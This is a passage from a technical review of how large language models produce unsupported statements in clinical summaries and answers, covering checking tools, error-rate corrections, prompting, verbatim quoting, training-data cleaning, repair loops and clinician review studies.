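"No evidence of pneumonia" and "evidence of pneumonia" differ by one word and have opposite meanings. Doctors also qualify diagnoses with "possible", "likely" or "rule out", and a summary can restate those diagnoses as facts. Liu and colleagues therefore included an explicit rule in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* that "certainty is part of the claim". If a clinician's summary mentions possible pneumonia, the model must label "She had pneumonia" as a contradiction. VeriFact's instructions have no separate rule about certainty, so the two systems could label the same claim differently.

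#### Abbreviations

Adams and colleagues examined a summary that wrongly linked the antibiotic azithromycin with "MAC ppx", short for the prevention of a bacterial infection that can affect people with HIV. An overlap check could find both terms in the notes and miss the mistake. Catching it requires knowing what the abbreviation means and why the patient was taking the drug.

#### Dates

A statement can be true on the day of admission and false at discharge. VeriFact can give the judge facts in order of time or relevance, and for claims, time order raised the best agreement from 86.0% to 88.8%. But time order can also make individual verdicts worse. One claim was that a patient had become confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. Both orderings used the same seven facts, including notes that attributed the confusion to an infection. The verdict changed from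 Not Supported in relevance order to Supported in time order, because a nurse had recorded that the patient took the pill, although she had not named it as the cause.

#### Copied passages

A summary can copy a note word for word and still be wrong. One summary in the study by Adams and colleagues repeated "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, but by discharge the patient was gravely ill. VeriFact treats every note as true, so an incorrect diagnosis that doctors copied into ten notes could outweigh a single correction.

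#### Evidence in many notes

If the search misses the right note, a supported claim looks unsupported. The table shows VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' standard on Llama's narratives for different numbers of retrieved facts.

| Facts retrieved for each statement | Claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 92.7% |

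Limiting the search to the latest hospital stay lowered agreement for claims from 88.8% to 83.6%. Chung and colleagues stopped at 50 facts because of hardware limits, although agreement was still rising.

### Correcting a rate for an imperfect check

The share of statements that a check flags is not the share that are unsupported, because the check misses some errors and flags some correct statements. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsupported statements that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of supported statements that it leaves alone. The flagged rate is therefore

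true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of statements, the true rate of unsupported statements is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Of 1,000 statements, about 67 are unsupported, and the check flags about 53 of them. It also flags about 47 of the 933 supported statements, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false alarms.

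When errors are rare, the result depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity.

| Flagged rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 93% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 80% | 95% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 97% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 5.9% |

With a specificity of 90%, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags. A negative estimate means that at least one of the inputs is wrong for that text.

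False alarms also make systems look more alike than they are. If 2% of one system's statements and 4% of another's are unsupported, the check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6.5% and 8.0% of their statements, respectively. The second system then appears to make only about a quarter more errors than the first, although it makes twice as many.

The correction requires sensitivity and specificity measured on similar text, because performance can change between texts as much as VeriFact's lower agreement on doctors' narratives shows. Overall agreement is not a substitute for them, because a check that agrees with clinicians on 94% of statements could have a specificity of 95% or 99%, depending on how many errors it misses.

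Clinicians can also review random samples of flagged and unflagged statements from the same set of summaries. In the example, they would find that about 53% of the flagged statements and 1.5% of the unflagged ones were unsupported. The true rate is then 10% × 53% + 90% × 1.5%, or again about 6.7%. The unflagged sample has to be large, because 200 unflagged statements would contain only about three unsupported ones.

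## Keeping generation to the source text

Checks miss some unsupported statements, so it helps to generate fewer of them. Researchers have tried to do this by rewording prompts, inserting quotations, cleaning training examples, asking clinicians for missing facts and not using the model for some tasks. They counted unsupported statements with and without the change only for cleaned training examples, so the evidence for the other methods is less direct.

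### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is to instruct the model to use only the source text. Yurt and colleagues wrote a typical instruction for ArchEHR-QA, the competition on patients' questions. They told the model to use only facts that the note supported, add no outside medical knowledge and avoid inference. If the note answered only part of the question, the model was to answer only that part.

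This single prompt, run with an open model on a desktop computer, scored 31.5 for similarity to the clinicians' answers. Arvan and colleagues scored 31.9 on the same cases with newer commercial models and three stages of prompting, and the best team scored 36.3. Yurt and colleagues did not compare prompts on this task, only models, so their score does not show what the restrictions contributed.

Telling a model to use only the source text can still leave many errors. Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 to add nothing that was not in the note, but 42% of its emergency summaries had an unsupported statement.

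A prompt can also give the model something to write when information is missing. The form-filling prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* includes the instruction "When uncertain, prefer 'not_documented' over guessing." But it also lets the model record what a note "strongly implies", which leaves room for clinical inference. Some fields also lack the "not documented" option. For lists, the model has to write "other" if the note is unclear, which a reader could mistake for a real finding of an unlisted kind.

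The clearest measurement of the effect of this kind of permission comes from exam results that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, in which GPT-4o recognised far more unanswerable questions after a warning. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on patients' records. It would also need to include answerable questions, to count any extra false refusals. Llama 4 made this kind of error in one ArchEHR-QA case, replying that there was no specific order for taking the medicines although the note had instructions for reducing a steroid in steps.

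### Writing the answer before choosing the evidence

Soni and Demner-Fushman tested whether the order of the work matters. They had three open models answer 100 patients' questions in three ways:

- **Together:** the model writes the answer and cites the note's sentences in one step.
- **Answer first:** the model writes the answer, and a second prompt has it add the citations.
- **Evidence first:** a program picks the sentences most similar to the question, and the model answers from those alone.

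A program returned any output that broke the formatting rules, with a description of the error, for up to five attempts. The table gives the strict citation F1 and the relevance score against the clinicians' answers.

| Method | F1, Llama 3.3 | F1, Llama 4 | F1, Mixtral | Relevance, Llama 3.3 | Relevance, Llama 4 | Relevance, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 43.7 | 50.0 | 42.4 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 |
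| Answer first | 47.7 | 51.8 | 47.7 | 33.0 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Evidence first | 40.6 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 33.0 |

Answering first and then citing sentences raised F1 by 1.8 to 5.3 points over doing both together, mainly because the models cited more sentences. Llama 4 cited 47.6% of the essential sentences, up from 41.8%, but the share of its citations that were essential fell from 62.4% to 56.9%.

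Choosing the evidence first did worse than a program that used no language model and quoted the most similar sentences up to the word limit, which had an F1 of 46.2. The filter had removed essential sentences before the text reached the models, so the result is stronger evidence against that filter than against choosing evidence first. In 2026 Majeedi and colleagues, who ranked first for finding evidence, also chose the evidence first and wrote their answers from it. Their answers scored 35.2, compared with 31.9 for Arvan and colleagues, who answered first.

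Improving citations does not necessarily reduce unsupported statements. Soni and Demner-Fushman also used AlignScore, an automatic estimate of how well one text supports another, to compare the answers with the question and the note's essential sentences. For all three models, answering first and then citing scored 0.7 to 1.3 points lower than doing both together. In one answer-first reply, Llama 4 correctly explained that a patient received antibiotics for pneumonia but added, without support from the note, that a chest X-ray had indicated low oxygen levels, which an X-ray cannot measure.

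Later teams improved their scores by running more prompts. Majeedi and colleagues used software to search for the best wording on 20 practice cases, then ran the evidence step five times and kept the sentences that most runs chose. This took about 25 model calls per case, plus six for the answer. Arvan and colleagues took a vote among seven set-ups, which raised F1 by 3.2 points over their best single set-up. They also had the model retry outputs that broke the rules. On the test set, 64.3% of outputs passed at the first attempt and all passed within five. But about 95% of the first-attempt errors were about length, so the retries mostly corrected the word count.

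The best-supported benefit of prompting in ArchEHR-QA is therefore a gain of a few points in how well answers cite the right sentences. None of these teams counted unsupported statements before and after changing a prompt.

### Quoting the record word for word

A system can avoid rewording altogether by giving extractive answers. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, describe a pipeline that does this in three steps:

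1. A model marks the sentences in the note that are relevant to the question.
2. A language model writes a template for the answer, with spaces for the sentences.
3. A program copies the marked sentences into the template unchanged, with their numbers.

The third step guarantees that the copied words are in the record, but not that they answer the question. When asked why a man had emergency surgery on his aorta, the system wrote that the repair "was performed due to:" and inserted three sentences from the record. Two described the ruptured aneurysm and the operation. The other said that his wound was healing well, which is true but cannot be a reason for the surgery. The template, which a model had written, made it look like one.

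A quotation can also be out of date. "Her creatinine was 1.9 mg/dL on admission" comes from the invented discharge note, but on its own it would mislead a reader who wanted to know the woman's kidney function at discharge. A line from a list of stopped medicines looks like a current prescription if the program prints it without the heading.

#### Scores against free generation

Kovács and colleagues compared their pipeline with the organisers' baseline, in which Llama 3.3 wrote answers freely and cited sentences.

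| Measure | Verbatim pipeline | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 42.0 | 30.7 |
| Strict citation F1 | 52.1 | 33.6 |
| Share of citations that were essential | 48.1% | 71.6% |
| Share of essential sentences cited | 56.8% | 21.9% |
| Relevance | 31.9 | 27.8 |

The pipeline's higher overall score came mostly from citing more sentences, and over half of its citations were to sentences that were not essential. The comparison does not isolate the effect of quoting, because the pipeline used a different model, Google's Gemma 3. The pipeline's answers also often exceeded the 75-word limit, and a model then shortened them, so many of the answers the organisers scored were no longer word-for-word quotations.

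The relevance scores may also favour quotation, because they appear to come from the preliminary scoring against the text of the note. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's tests, the program that only quoted similar sentences scored 45.0 against the note and 30.3 against the clinicians' answers. The relevance scores therefore add little to the case for quoting, which depends on what the third step makes impossible.

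Finding the sentences does not require a large model. Kovács and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 58,000 sentences from artificial notes that Gemma had written. The pipeline scored 41.9 overall with this classifier, almost the same as when Gemma chose the sentences.

#### Copying and selecting

Asking a language model to copy text is less reliable than having a program do it. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on British clinical guidelines, which contain no patient data. One method instructed the model to return exact sentences. Another numbered the lines of the guideline, had the model return only the numbers of the relevant lines, and used a program to print them.

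Both large and small models did better when they selected line numbers than when they copied text. In the best case, the selected lines contained 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. Ive and colleagues also tried asking for the smallest safe set of sentences, each labelled with the reason for including it. That reduced irrelevant text but led to systematic omissions. A comparable omission from a patient's record might be an answer that gives the dose of a drug but leaves out the instruction to stop it after a week.

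The remaining difficulty is choosing which text to quote. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) applied the same pipeline to questions about research papers and compared the selected text with passages that people had marked as answers. A small trained model found only 45% of the marked words, and about 65% of the words it selected were marked. With one prompt, a general language model found 73% of the marked words, but only 34% of the words it selected were marked. A pipeline like this can't add facts to the text it quotes, but it can still leave out half of the answer.

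### Cleaning the training examples

Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether removing unsupported facts from doctors' letters would stop a model trained on the letters from adding similar details. They deleted or replaced by hand every passage that the two medical students had marked in the 100 letters.

They trained one version of Llama 2 on the 100 original letters and another on the cleaned letters. GPT-4 was given five original letters, five cleaned letters or no examples in its prompt. Each set-up then generated letters about the same 20 hospital stays, and the students marked the errors without knowing which set-up had produced each letter. The error counts include a few contradictions.

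| Model and examples | Marked passages in 20 letters | Average per letter | Missing key facts per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original letters | 52 | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned letters | 31 | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original letters | 14 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned letters | 8 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 9 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning reduced the number of marked passages in Llama 2's output by 40% and hardly changed the number of key facts the model left out. Most of the reduction was in whole facts. Unsupported medicines fell from nine to one and unsupported conditions from 16 to seven, while stray words such as "mild" fell only from 11 to 10. In the letter about a made-up case, Llama 2 no longer invented a dose of metformin after cleaning, but it still incorrectly wrote that the patient had gone home on antibiotics.

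These differences are uncertain because each set-up had only 20 letters and the number of marked passages varied a lot from letter to letter. For Llama 2, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly −0.3 to 2.4 passages per letter if the two groups of letters are treated as independent. The interval would probably be narrower if it accounted for both groups covering the same hospital stays. For GPT-4, cleaning reduced the total by six marked passages.

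Each student spent 36 hours marking the doctors' letters, including settling disagreements. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned examples, so leaving the doctors' letters out of the prompt may be enough for a capable model.

#### A later test

In May 2026, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues returned to the same task in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, using a small version of Llama 3.1. They measured how uncleaned letters affect this newer model, but did not test cleaned ones. They also tried *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of texts to favour one over the other. Each pair consisted of the model's first draft and a revision with fewer unsupported statements. A program that searches for medical terms missing from the source guided the revision, so nobody had to mark the letters by hand.

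Two clinicians counted the errors without knowing which method had produced each letter.

| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Training on doctors' letters | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on the doctors' letters more than doubled the unsupported statements, which fits Hegselmann and colleagues' explanation for their results. Unsupported procedures rose from two to 11 and unsupported medicines from one to eight. Compared with using a prompt alone, preference training reduced unsupported statements by two thirds but did not reduce the number of contradictions. A program that looks for new medical terms would often miss contradictions, because they may contain only terms that appear in the source.

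The clinicians also rated the letters as more relevant after preference training (3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.23 for the prompt alone), so the model had not avoided errors simply by leaving out important facts. The total of 15 is for the best preference-trained version, which may make the method look somewhat better than it would be on new letters. Preference training also helped less with a small version of Gemma 3, which made fewer errors to begin with. Its total fell only from 15 to 13, according to a single clinician.

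OpenAI's GPT-5, with a prompt alone, made 36 errors, more than the much smaller Llama. GPT-5's letters scored 4.08 for relevance, so they may have included more facts and therefore more chances for error. Different reviewers counted GPT-4's nine errors in the earlier study, so that lower count does not establish that GPT-5 is worse.

### Asking the clinician

If the source text lacks a fact that a note needs, a system can send the doctor a question about it. Hospitals in the United States employ specialists who send doctors written questions about gaps in their notes, partly so that bills are correct. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) automated this process at Amazon.

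Cohen and colleagues first looked at why facts were missing from generated notes of 3,000 real primary care visits. A model judged that 33% of the missing facts were only in the patient's chart, 32% were examination findings or measurements that nobody had said aloud, and 15% were in the transcript but had been left out of the note. They estimate that a short question to the clinician could recover about 47% of the missing facts, including the unspoken findings. Fox and colleagues found that some commercial AI scribes invented examinations. Asking the clinician a question such as "What was heard on lung auscultation?", a real example from a medical scribe, lets the clinician supply the finding instead.

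The system works in a loop:

1. The model drafts a note, a list of billing codes or a list of orders, such as tests and prescriptions, from the transcript.
2. It asks the one question, of at most 20 words, whose answer would most improve the draft. If no question would help, it must abstain, and the loop ends.
3. The clinician answers in at most five words.
4. The model updates the draft and returns to the second step, up to a set number of questions.

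The table gives results for three limits on the number of questions. A note's score is the percentage of the facts in a reference note that it contains. Codes and orders are scored by how well they match a reference list. For some tests, Cohen and colleagues removed parts of the conversation or made them vague.

| Task and conversations | No questions | Up to one | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, real visits | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
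| Notes, simulated visits with facts made vague | 67.7 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| Billing codes, real visits | 31.4 | 38.7 | 44.3 |
| Orders, complete conversations | 70.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 |
| Orders, conversations with parts removed | 51.7 | 59.8 | 65.9 |

Questions helped most when the conversation lacked information, and slightly lowered the score for orders when the conversation was complete. Notes of real visits improved by only 1.9 points.

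No clinicians took part in these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questions and could see the original transcript and the reference answer, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a busy doctor would achieve. The same model also wrote the drafts and questions and judged the notes. The scores for notes measure only completeness, so a note could gain facts and still contain every invented statement. The study therefore does not show that asking questions reduces unsupported statements.

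Asking a question can add details that the source does not contain. Of 21,309 questions about real visits, 1,834 (9%) made the result worse. In 32% of those cases, the answer added a detail that the source did not document, such as the side of the body or a dose. In 40%, the answer contained nothing new, but the model rewrote the draft and introduced mistakes. The most common fault in the questions themselves (39%) was asking about something already settled, when the model should not have asked. Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft unchanged when an answer adds no new information.

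### Taking a task away from the model

A program can display some information as it is, and having a model rewrite it only adds risk. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, reached this conclusion about vital signs at three hospitals in Taiwan. The hospitals used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the handover document that nurses write for the next shift. Each section had its own prompt and its own data from the record system.

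All the prompts instructed the model to use only the data provided and to add no new values, assumptions or inferences. Several also specified what to write when there was nothing to report, such as "No surgical records available." In testing, the model still sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the record. An average calculated correctly from the individual readings would count as grounded in this report, but it could cause the next nurse to miss a brief fever.

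Chen and colleagues tightened the prompts and required a nurse to review every document. They considered the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they had the system display the recorded values directly instead of using the model for that section. This removes the model's errors from the section and takes little extra work, because the values were already in the system.

The same reasoning could apply to other sections. The published prompts also have the model extract laboratory results and blood glucose readings, which are numbers from a database. For the recommendations section, the prompt tells the model to generate "comprehensive nursing care recommendations", which may lead it to add content from outside the record. Chen and colleagues found the model more reliable at picking out abnormal findings from written reports, but they did not measure its error rate in any section.

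After the hospitals introduced the system, the average time to complete a handover document fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes per patient to 1.2–2.5 minutes, although the earlier figures cover only one month. Nurses changed 51–86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues did not classify the changes, so it is unclear how many corrected unsupported statements and how many added information or changed the wording.

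## Checking and repairing the output

After a model has written a question-answer pair or a summary, a program can discard the doubtful parts, rewrite them or mark them for a clinician. Discarding and rewriting can also damage correct text, so an evaluation needs to measure that damage as well as the number of errors removed.

### Answering the question again

Researchers often filter generated question-answer pairs by having a model answer each question a second time from the source text alone. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, introduced the method at Google for passages from Wikipedia:

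1. A model picks a few words of the passage as an answer, such as "1903".
2. Another model writes a question for that answer, such as when the Red Sox first went to the World Series.
3. A further model answers the question from the passage without seeing the original answer.
4. A program keeps the pair if the two answers match.

Two matching answers can both be wrong. Alberti and colleagues inspected 90 pairs by hand and found that 39% of the 46 pairs the filter kept were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 it discarded. The filter kept 30% or 40% of all pairs, depending on the data used to train the models. If the inspected pairs were typical, it discarded between 38% and 49% of the correct ones. Models trained on the filtered pairs still did better than models trained on unfiltered pairs. The models were versions of BERT, which are far weaker than current models, so these percentages are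 a poor guide to how a filter built today would perform.

Newer models can both write question-answer pairs and check them. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) describes a filter in which GPT-4 writes a question and answer, then answers the question again without seeing its first answer. The two answers can match even when the source text doesn't support them, so the filter checks only whether GPT-4 is consistent.

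The filter is better at catching random slips, which are unlikely to recur in the same form, than errors the model would repeat. For example, a model might ask of the invented discharge note, "Which antibiotic did she take home?" For the treatment at home, the note mentions only "oral antibiotics", but the model might answer "azithromycin" because the woman received it in hospital and it also comes as a tablet. If the same model reasons the same way when it sees the question again, it gives the same answer and the pair passes. GPT-4o's question about whether the feeding tube was working would probably pass too, since GPT-4o could again quote the sentence about unchanged placement.

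Using a different model for the second answer should help, although models trained on similar text can make the same guess. The second model must also be able to reply that the answer is missing, or some of its guesses at unanswerable questions will match the first model's.

### What the filter keeps

Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and the source text does not contain the answer to 380 of them. A filter rejects 90% of the unanswerable questions but also 10% of the answerable ones.

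| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 62 | 342 | 404 |
| Kept | 558 | 38 | 596 |

The filter reduces the share of unanswerable questions from 38% to 6.4% (38 of 596), but it also discards 62 answerable questions. The starting share is similar to what Bai and colleagues found for GPT-4o's question-section pairs under a plain instruction. Both of the filter's rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the share of unanswerable questions it catches. If it caught only 70%, 114 would remain and make up 17% of the kept set.

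A second pass with the same rates would leave about four unanswerable questions among 506, or 0.8%, if its mistakes were independent of those in the first pass. If the same model did both passes, most of the 38 that survived the first could survive the second for the same reason.

Filtering is less worthwhile when few questions are unanswerable from the source text. If 100 of the 1,000 were unanswerable, the filter would reject 90 of them and 90 answerable questions.

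The good questions it loses tend to be the harder ones. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) points out that some high-quality pairs are difficult for the filtering model. With patient records, these are likely to be questions that need clinical inference, share no words with the source text or depend on evidence spread over many notes. Questions with long lists as answers may also be lost, because the second list may omit one drug or name the drugs differently. The remaining questions would then be easier and closer to the wording of the record, which is the weakness Bai and colleagues were trying to avoid.

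*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) proposes writing two questions for each answer and filtering them separately. If the filter had an independent 10% chance of rejecting each good question, it would reject both only 1% of the time.

The filter also removes the unanswerable questions that researchers need when they train a model to decline to answer. Alberti and colleagues made such examples by pairing a question with a different part of the same Wikipedia page. This would be riskier with a patient's record, where several notes often repeat the same fact, so a different part might still contain the answer.

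### Rewriting unsupported sentences

Discarding a whole summary loses much more than discarding a question. *CARE*, a paper on a system that marks doubtful sentences, tested rules that reject any summary likely to contain an unsupported sentence. To leave no more than 15% of summaries with an undetected error, those rules had to reject 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many without errors.

Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, tried repairing the draft instead. Their system, released in February 2026, works as follows:

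1. A program scores the sentences of the source text and keeps a fixed share of them.
2. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, drafts a summary from the kept sentences.
3. The system runs two checks on each sentence of the draft: an entailment check against the full source text, and a measure of the model's attention to it.
4. The model rewrites the sentences that fail either check.
5. The system repeats the checks and the rewriting until it meets a stopping rule.

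Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For each token in the summary, the system calculates

attention to the source text / attention to all earlier text

and averages the result over the sentence. A low average suggests that the model was relying on what it had already written.

In one example, the source text described a patient who had been well until 10 days earlier, but the draft called him a "10-year-old male". The draft also reported a benign tumour although the pathology result was still pending. The system flagged both errors.

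The design could leave some errors in place. The rewriting step uses only the sentences kept at the start, so it may lack the fact needed for a correction. The loop also stops when the checks flag no new sentences, even if a sentence from the previous round still fails. The published formula for scoring source sentences would give every sentence the same score, because the attention weights from each token add up to 1, so the program presumably calculates something slightly different.

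#### Results and their judge

A larger Llama model scored the summaries from 1 to 5. The table compares AgenticSum with Llama 3.2 3B on its own, for MIMIC hospital notes and for consultations.

| Score | Llama, MIMIC | AgenticSum, MIMIC | Llama, consultations | AgenticSum, consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content (lower is better) | 2.11 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Factual consistency | 3.79 | 4.01 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
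| Completeness | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.14 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.38 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 4.23 |

The improvement in unsupported content is small, and the judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote and revised the summaries, so the two may miss the same errors. The judge's instructions also resemble those for the entailment check, since both prohibit outside medical knowledge. The entailment check also rejects clinical inference, so the repair might remove "She had pneumonia" from a summary of the invented note.

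Completeness rose slightly, so there is no sign that the repairs removed much important information. But completeness is a general score from the same judge rather than a count of omissions, and Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the system does not address subtle omissions.

It is also unclear how many unsupported statements each step removed, because when Piya and Beheshti added the steps one at a time, they measured only how closely the summaries matched reference texts. On MIMIC, the overlap in two-word sequences was 7.2 for Llama alone, 5.6 after selecting sentences, 7.9 after adding the rewriting step and 12.6 with the full stopping rule.

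The difference was larger in people's ratings than in the judge's. In a survey, 23 participants compared an original draft with its repaired version for three cases, rating the severity of hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). Average ratings were between 3.74 and 4.13 for the original drafts and between 1.91 and 2.09 for the repaired versions. However, at most eight participants had a medical degree. Every original draft contained errors, so the survey could not show whether the system damages a correct one, and it did not cover omissions.

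### Fact-checking with rules

Some systems find errors but don't correct them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, December 2025) describes a checker that uses no generative model. It splits the summary and the patient's record into claims with four parts: a subject such as a drug, what the claim is about, a value and a time. For each claim in the summary, it finds the most similar claim in the record and compares the two using fixed rules. For example, the numbers must match, and "no pneumonia" cannot match "treated for pneumonia".

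The researchers tested it on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries of MIMIC-III records. The summaries were written by a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained for the task. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the rates they report.

| | Actually supported | Actually unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts the claim | 2,340 | 288 |
| Checker flags the claim | 502 | 656 |

The checker caught 69% of the unsupported claims, but 43% of its flags were false alarms. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the unsupported share from 24.9% to 11.0%, but it would also remove 502 supported claims, which is nearly five per summary and about 18% of all supported claims. Zeba and colleagues did not delete or rewrite any claims, so they did not measure how a repair would affect omissions.

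Two clinicians rated the summaries for accuracy and completeness and found 97 of the 104 (93%) consistent with the record. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the average summary has nine unsupported claims. The clinicians may have overlooked or forgiven small mismatches when they rated whole summaries. The paper's discussion also gives a lower figure, with about 85% of a random subset judged clinically acceptable. Using clinicians avoids having a model grade the output of related models, but they rated the summaries as Llama wrote them, so their ratings measure the generator's quality and not any improvement from the checker.

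### A validator that adds and rewrites

A repair loop can also be used mainly to fix omissions. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NHS England created records for 70 fictional patients, with 20 to 50 notes each. GPT-4o first writes a timeline of the hospital stay and then a note for each event. A validator, a model with its own prompt, compares the note with the timeline and the patient's details and rewrites it if necessary. The loop can run several times, with each validator checking the previous one's work.

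The validator mainly checks that the note contains every detail of the event, and it allows extra realistic details if they are consistent with the event. This is reasonable for fictional patients, because the note can't misrepresent a real person's history and it becomes the source text for any tool researchers test on it. The same instruction would be dangerous for a summary of a real patient's record, because plausible details that aren't in the record are the errors that checking should remove.

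Poulett and colleagues also use a model to score how well notes match the timeline, but they don't report how the scores compare with and without the validator. The pipeline usually uses GPT-4o, so a scoring model based on it could make the same mistakes as the validator. After the last validation, the pipeline adds typing errors and model-generated abbreviations.

Checking one record at a time can also miss a pattern across records. GPT-4o gave almost every fictional patient a penicillin allergy, which is common enough to look plausible in any single record. The team corrected this by drawing allergies at random according to how common they are nationally.

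### Marking sentences for a clinician

*CARE* leaves the summary unchanged and highlights the sentences that need attention. A small version of GPT-5 scores each sentence five times, giving 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported. Sentences are highlighted if their average score is at or below a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold with example summaries in which the full GPT-5 had labelled the unsupported sentences. If *k* of *n* examples would still contain an unmarked unsupported sentence, the threshold is acceptable when

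(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 15%

With 350 examples, *k* can be at most 51. New summaries should then stay within the 15% limit on average, if they resemble the examples.

Across five sets of documents, *CARE* marked between 8% and 24% of summary sentences. It caught 83% to 95% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported and, in a smaller sample, 88% of those that clinicians had identified. In one example from the paper, a clinician would have to check six of 33 sentences, two of which were unsupported.

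This approach, too, is weaker when the labels used to set the threshold share the small model's mistakes. When researchers deliberately added matching errors to the labels, the share of summaries with an unmarked unsupported sentence rose to 16–17% on two sets of documents and 27% on a hospital's private discharge summaries. Using clinicians' labels would avoid this dependence on a related model.

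*CARE* also highlights source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. For long documents, it had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source text to reach its target, which would save a reader little work.

### What clinicians catch

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to read the draft before it enters the record or reaches the patient. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this review by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 generated draft replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out without any edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, Epocrates reports. Only one physician sent no replies with errors, according to Medical Economics'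 *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*. Four drafts cannot represent every kind of error, but the physicians missed most of these even though the replies were shorter than hospital summaries.

*CARE*'s clinician study covered longer documents. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews of consultation notes and hospital-course summaries, 37 of them with highlights.

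| Result | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Omissions the clinicians found themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions found by the clinicians or highlighted by *CARE* | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Even in a study about errors, clinicians working alone left more than half of the unsupported sentences unchanged. The improvement to 56% may not be due to the highlights, because clinicians corrected 51% of the highlighted unsupported sentences and 58% of the unhighlighted ones. The rise in omissions that clinicians found on their own could also be due to chance. The 79.0% figure includes every omission that *CARE* highlighted, whether or not the clinician acted on it. According to GPT-5's assessment of the edited summaries, omissions fell by about 12 percentage points both with and without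 highlights.

Without highlights, one clinician found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%, so if a hospital assigns one reviewer to each document, the share of omissions it catches may depend heavily on the reviewer.

#### Lessons from dictation

Doctors were correcting drafts made by speech recognition software before language models began writing clinical documents. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, published in 2018, counted the errors in 75 dictated discharge summaries at each stage of correction. The software's drafts had 3,892 errors. Professional transcriptionists reduced these to 195, and 163 remained after doctors reviewed and signed the documents.

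The doctors' review reduced medication errors from 14 to six. The counts for diagnoses (nine), symptoms (seven) and physical examinations (14) did not change. Doctors may have concentrated on medicines because a wrong dose is an obvious danger. Review was more effective in 83 office notes, where it reduced total errors from 128 to 53.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted notes, cites a much larger benefit from human review of speech-recognition notes, with clinically significant errors falling from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictation errors are probably easier to catch than unsupported statements, because they often produce odd or ungrammatical text and the doctor knows what the sentence should have been. An invented follow-up appointment reads like normal text. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially difficult to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something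 is missing.

#### Time and links to the source

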